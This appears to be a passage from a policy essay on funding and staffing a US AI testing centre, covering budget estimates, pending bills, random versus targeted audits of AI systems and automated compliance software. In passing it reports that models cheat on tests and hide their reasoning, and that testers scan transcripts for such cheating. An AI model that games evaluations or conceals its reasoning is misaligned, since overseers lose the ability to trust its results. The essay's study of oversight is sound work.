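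The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the staff needed for each of the centre's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. It puts the cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year, which is a federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs. It adds 10 percent for overhead, then 10 percent of that total for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing. A centre that could do all the tasks would cost $84 million a year. These figures imply a staff of about 185 and less than $6 million for computing. A "limited" centre that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million, enough for about 57 people.

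Even $84 million may be too little. The Institute expects that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. Tests seem unlikely to last that long when models cheat on them and get better at hiding their reasoning. The Institute also doesn't estimate the cost of a secure facility like the Federation's.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends $50–100 million a year. The think tank is close to the Trump administration, so the administration's critics aren't the only ones who support a much larger centre. But all three groups were arguing for a bigger centre, and none measured what an extra evaluator would find. The best evidence that money helps is still the imperfect comparison with the UK institute.

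A larger budget also won't help an agency hire specialists if federal pay limits are too low to attract them. The America First Policy Institute notes that ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The group suggests a reserve of part-time specialists, tried first at the Pentagon, who would work for the government up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. They could help an agency test its own fraud tool, but an engineer who also works for an AI developer shouldn't test that company's models or its rivals'.

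### More duties by voice vote

Congress is considering a smaller increase. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre in law, under its fourth name, and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to approve the money in a separate appropriation, which for 2026 was at most $10 million. The bill would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, for as much as the vice president earns.

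Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. At that meeting, Obernolte offered amendments to raise the authorisation to $100 million and to let the centre hire as many experts as it needed, but he withdrew both. The committee accepted three other amendments that gave the centre more work: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and tracking AI that does AI research. Six other bills the committee approved that day would also give NIST more work, including a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems.

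Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but conceded that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the figure to a House rule that keeps bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. No similar rule limits the number of duties, so the committee could add three by voice vote while the money for them had to wait. This may partly explain why policies accumulate faster than staff, even when the legislators involved want both.

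| Plan for the US centre | Money per year | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | About $15 million, a third of it a loan | 20 to 30 full-time staff |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Up to 15 experts on higher pay |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" | $26 million | Basic tests for the main dangers |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster tests of leading models, more work on Chinese ones |
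| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | More staff and a wider advisory role |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million once | 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure facility |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" | $84 million | Every readiness task in the AI Action Plan |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | A testing centre that also receives developers' incident reports |

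The last row comes from Axios' *AI+ Government*, which reports that the draft would provide the money from 2027 to 2029. The White House's request, as the Institute for Progress describes it, is $7 million more than the House bill would authorise.

The bill would help more with influence than with money. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any interagency discussion it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Nobody had to consult the centre when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. But the centre would get no power to demand a model or regulate a developer. Its director could choose whether to publish evaluations, so the bill wouldn't end the reported halt to publication. The law would expire after five years.

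Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have a separate bill that would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

### Six tests drawn at random

An agency doesn't need a new law to change which systems it tests. Suppose four of the invented agency's 40 systems have files that report tests the vendor never ran. All 40 files look complete, so they all pass the document check. A full test of any of the four systems would reveal that its file is false.

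If the agency picks *n* systems at random, its chance of finding at least one false file is:

P = 1 − [(40 − n) × (39 − n) × (38 − n) × (37 − n)] / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37)

The fraction is the chance that the agency misses all four false files. It leaves 40 − *n* of the 40 systems untested, so its chance of missing the first false file is (40 − *n*)/40. If it misses the first, 39 − *n* of the other 39 systems are untested, so its chance of missing the second is (39 − *n*)/39, and so on.

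With no other duties, the 12 engineers could test 15 systems a year. The chance of missing every false file would then be (25 × 24 × 23 × 22) / 2,193,360, or about 0.14, so the agency would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one. After checking the documents and writing its 17 reports, the agency can test only six systems. The chance of missing every false file rises to (34 × 33 × 32 × 31) / 2,193,360, or about 0.51, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 49 percent.

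If the agency draws a fresh sample of six to test each year and the false files stay false, it has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one within three years. It probably won't find them all, because six tests turn up an average of only 0.6 false files a year. But finding even one would show that complete files can't be trusted, which 40 document checks would never reveal.

The calculation assumes that a test always exposes a false file. If each test has an even chance of exposing a false file, six tests expose at least one just 27 percent of the time. An agency that makes its tests shallower so it can run more could therefore end up worse off.

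Random tests may also discourage false files, because no vendor can be sure of escaping, but how well this works depends on the penalty. With six tests a year, each vendor has a 15 percent chance of being picked. If a false file saves the vendor $200,000 and the vendor cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed about $1.3 million to make honesty cheaper. With 15 tests, a penalty of about $533,000 would be enough. An agency with few engineers therefore needs strong legal powers more than a large agency does, and CAISSI lacks both the engineers and the powers.

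### Inspectors in California and Gujarat

Random inspections have worked in at least one setting. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, avoided this problem because California's workplace safety regulator had chosen some firms in dangerous industries at random. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator could have picked but didn't.

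Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. Firms evidently change what they do when an inspector looks at their machines and can fine them.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report a less encouraging experiment in Gujarat with the same pollution regulator as in their study of auditors. They roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

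The regulator was already sending its inspectors where they mattered most. Under its own schedule, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to cleaner plants, and inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on them. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator's information about plants was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

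The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. In California the researchers compared random visits with no random visit, while in Gujarat they added random visits to a schedule that already covered the worst plants. An agency should therefore test the systems it suspects most if its suspicions are reliable. A new AI overseer can't yet know whether they are, because it has tested too few systems to learn what a bad system's paperwork looks like.

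A mixture partly protects against bad guesses. Suppose the invented agency's staff read the 40 files and list ten that look suspicious. The list includes three of the four false files if the staff have good judgement, but none if their judgement is bad or the vendors have learned what looks suspicious.

| How the agency picks six systems | Chance of finding a false file if the list is good | If the list is bad |
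|---|---|---|
| All at random | 49% | 49% |
| All from the list | 97% | 0% |
| Four from the list, two at random from the rest | 84% | 25% |

With the two random tests, the agency detects somewhat less when the list is good. But those tests can show that the list is bad, which the agency would never discover by testing only systems it already suspected. A sensible agency might start with mostly random tests and test more of the systems it suspects as results come in. NIST faces much the same choice with the National Vulnerability Database, now that its analysts enrich only the flaws on its priority list. Enriching a small random sample of the others would show what that list misses.

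### Orders that an agency can carry out

Cutting reports frees up hours that better choices can't. If the legislature and the budget office cut the invented agency's 17 reports to five, its engineers could test 12 systems a year instead of six, and the chance of finding a false file would rise from 49 to 78 percent. Because this requires no new hires, it looks like the cheapest remedy for a shortage of time, though whoever requested each report would have to give it up.

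Legislators could also work out the cost of a duty before they impose it. Testing all 40 systems every year and filing every report takes about 39 engineers. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per engineer, that comes to $13.7 million a year, compared with $4.2 million for the 12 engineers the agency has. A legislature that saw the $9.5 million shortfall beforehand could fund it, charge the vendors (as the FDA charges drug companies) or require fewer tests. If it ignored the shortfall, it would find it harder to blame the agency later.

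A testable order states what the agency must find out and what it must do with the result. "Conduct pre-deployment testing" could become "run the tool on 500 past claims known to be honest, publish the number it flags, and switch it off if that exceeds 25." The agency could still choose the wrong 500 claims, and 25 might be the wrong limit for another kind of tool. But anyone with access to the claims could repeat the test, which helps most when an agency is short of expertise.

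Deadlines are harder to get right. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the centre, three months to appoint a director and 180 days to define which models the centre covers. All three periods start when the bill becomes law, whether or not Congress has appropriated money by then. The department could probably meet these deadlines, since the centre already exists. A deadline for testing every leading model would be harder to meet if reaching full capacity takes more than 18 months, as the Federation of American Scientists expects.

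A legislature could instead count the deadline from the day the agency has a set number of qualified testers. But an agency or a government that dislikes the duty could then avoid it by never hiring them. The European Commission's original plan for the AI Act guarded against this by setting a latest date for the duties to start. It would also help if an outsider, such as GAO, decided when the agency was ready.

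The evidence for these changes is thinner than the evidence on inspections. No researcher in this field has given some agencies better-written orders than others and compared the results. The case for the changes relies on examples such as the better filing rates under the 2024 OMB memo, but those rates measure whether agencies filed plans, not whether they tested systems.

### Software that reads the filings

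AI can read 40 files in minutes, so it may seem an obvious answer to a staff shortage. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that developers will have to use it, because a modern AI system can contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and may change before a human assessor finishes checking it. The paper also cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act by traditional methods could take up to 17 percent of a system's total cost.

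One proposal is a program with two parts. The "Inspector" checks information about a system for breaches of the law. When it finds one, it passes the details to the "Mechanic", which repairs the fault by, for example, filtering the data or retraining the model. The Inspector then checks again, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing wrong.

How well this works depends heavily on the information given to the Inspector, which Marino and Lane want to be complete, up to date and verifiable. If a vendor leaves out the one bad test result, the Inspector may wrongly pass the system. They consider this error especially serious because the Mechanic then won't fix the fault. Verification is the weakest point, since they describe proving facts about a system without direct access to it as an open problem.

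The cycle could also produce checkbox compliance by itself. The Mechanic can change a system's documentation as well as its code and data, so if the Inspector reads only documents, improving them is enough to end the cycle. Marino and Lane intend the program to work on the whole system, but a short-staffed regulator would probably start with the filings because it receives those.

Automating the document checks wouldn't free enough time for the invented agency to run even one more test. Software that halved the time the agency spends on its own reports would save 5,100 hours and raise the number of tests from six to ten. That would give the agency a 70 percent chance of finding a false file, as long as its superiors didn't then ask for twice as many reports.

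A program that reads filings can still help if the agency uses it to decide what to test. Software could produce the list of ten suspicious files as easily as staff could, and the list would be useful even if most of the ten turned out to be honest. But vendors can use similar software to revise a filing until nothing in it looks suspicious, so the agency would need to choose some of its tests at random to notice when that happens.

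AI seems more promising for examining what a system did than for reading what its owner wrote about it. The US and UK institutes already use AI to search test transcripts for cheating. People still have to check the results, but each hour of their time covers many more test runs.

### Capacity first or duties first

People who agree on these remedies can still disagree about their order. One view is that governments should build capacity before they impose duties. NIST promised to clear its backlog without enough analysts, and the EU set dates for high-risk systems before it had the standards. Both had to back down, and those involved learned that the dates weren't serious. Staff who spend their first years approving files they can't check may also keep working that way after help arrives.

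However, an agency may never gain capacity until it has a duty to use it. A finance ministry has little reason to pay for inspectors who have nothing to inspect yet. Much of the growth of Ireland's data protection authority came after the GDPR gave it cases it couldn't avoid. Similarly, AI companies created responsible-AI roles because they expected regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that perhaps nothing will happen until "some scary thing happens", and that there may then be a lot of interest in strengthening the centre.

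Congress could impose duties on developers before it adds the staff to check compliance, even if no one intends to. In July 2026, House members introduced a separate bill, drawn from the draft Great American AI Act, that would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). If Congress passed that bill but not the one for the testing centre, developers would have to produce reports, but the government would have no new staff to check them.

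Giving agencies new duties has generally been a poor way to force hiring. Environmental agencies in Europe got many more policies to carry out without the staff to match, and few US agencies asked Congress for people to support their new chief AI officers. Ireland is a useful exception. Its authority had to supervise named companies, people could complain, and a European board could overrule it, so its failures were hard to hide.

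A third position is to cut duties until they fit the staff. NIST did this with its vulnerability database in April 2026, which was more honest than making another promise it couldn't keep. The America First Policy Institute says the testing centre has "more missions than people", though it also recommends four broad roles for it, from writing standards to serving as industry's first point of contact. Duties that someone values are hard to cut. Officials who never wanted the tests might also underfund the agency, then drop the tests because it lacks the staff.

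The choice of which duties to drop matters a great deal. Dropping the invented agency's duty to test would free 7,200 hours but leave it with a full set of reports on systems that nobody had examined. If reports were dropped first, the agency could keep examining systems, though it would produce fewer reports.

The right order also depends on who controls the incoming work. A department controls how many AI tools it switches on, so the duty to test each tool before it runs can come first. Managers who want more tools then have a reason to ask for more testers. The Department of Agriculture ignored a similar rule, so this approach works only if someone outside the department can enforce it.

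CAISSI can't slow down the developers in the same way, so a promise to test every model should wait until the centre has enough staff. But some duties on developers need hardly any agency staff and could start at once, such as keeping full logs of safety tests and giving government testers access on request. If a developer deletes its logs in 2027, engineers the centre hires in 2028 can't recover them.
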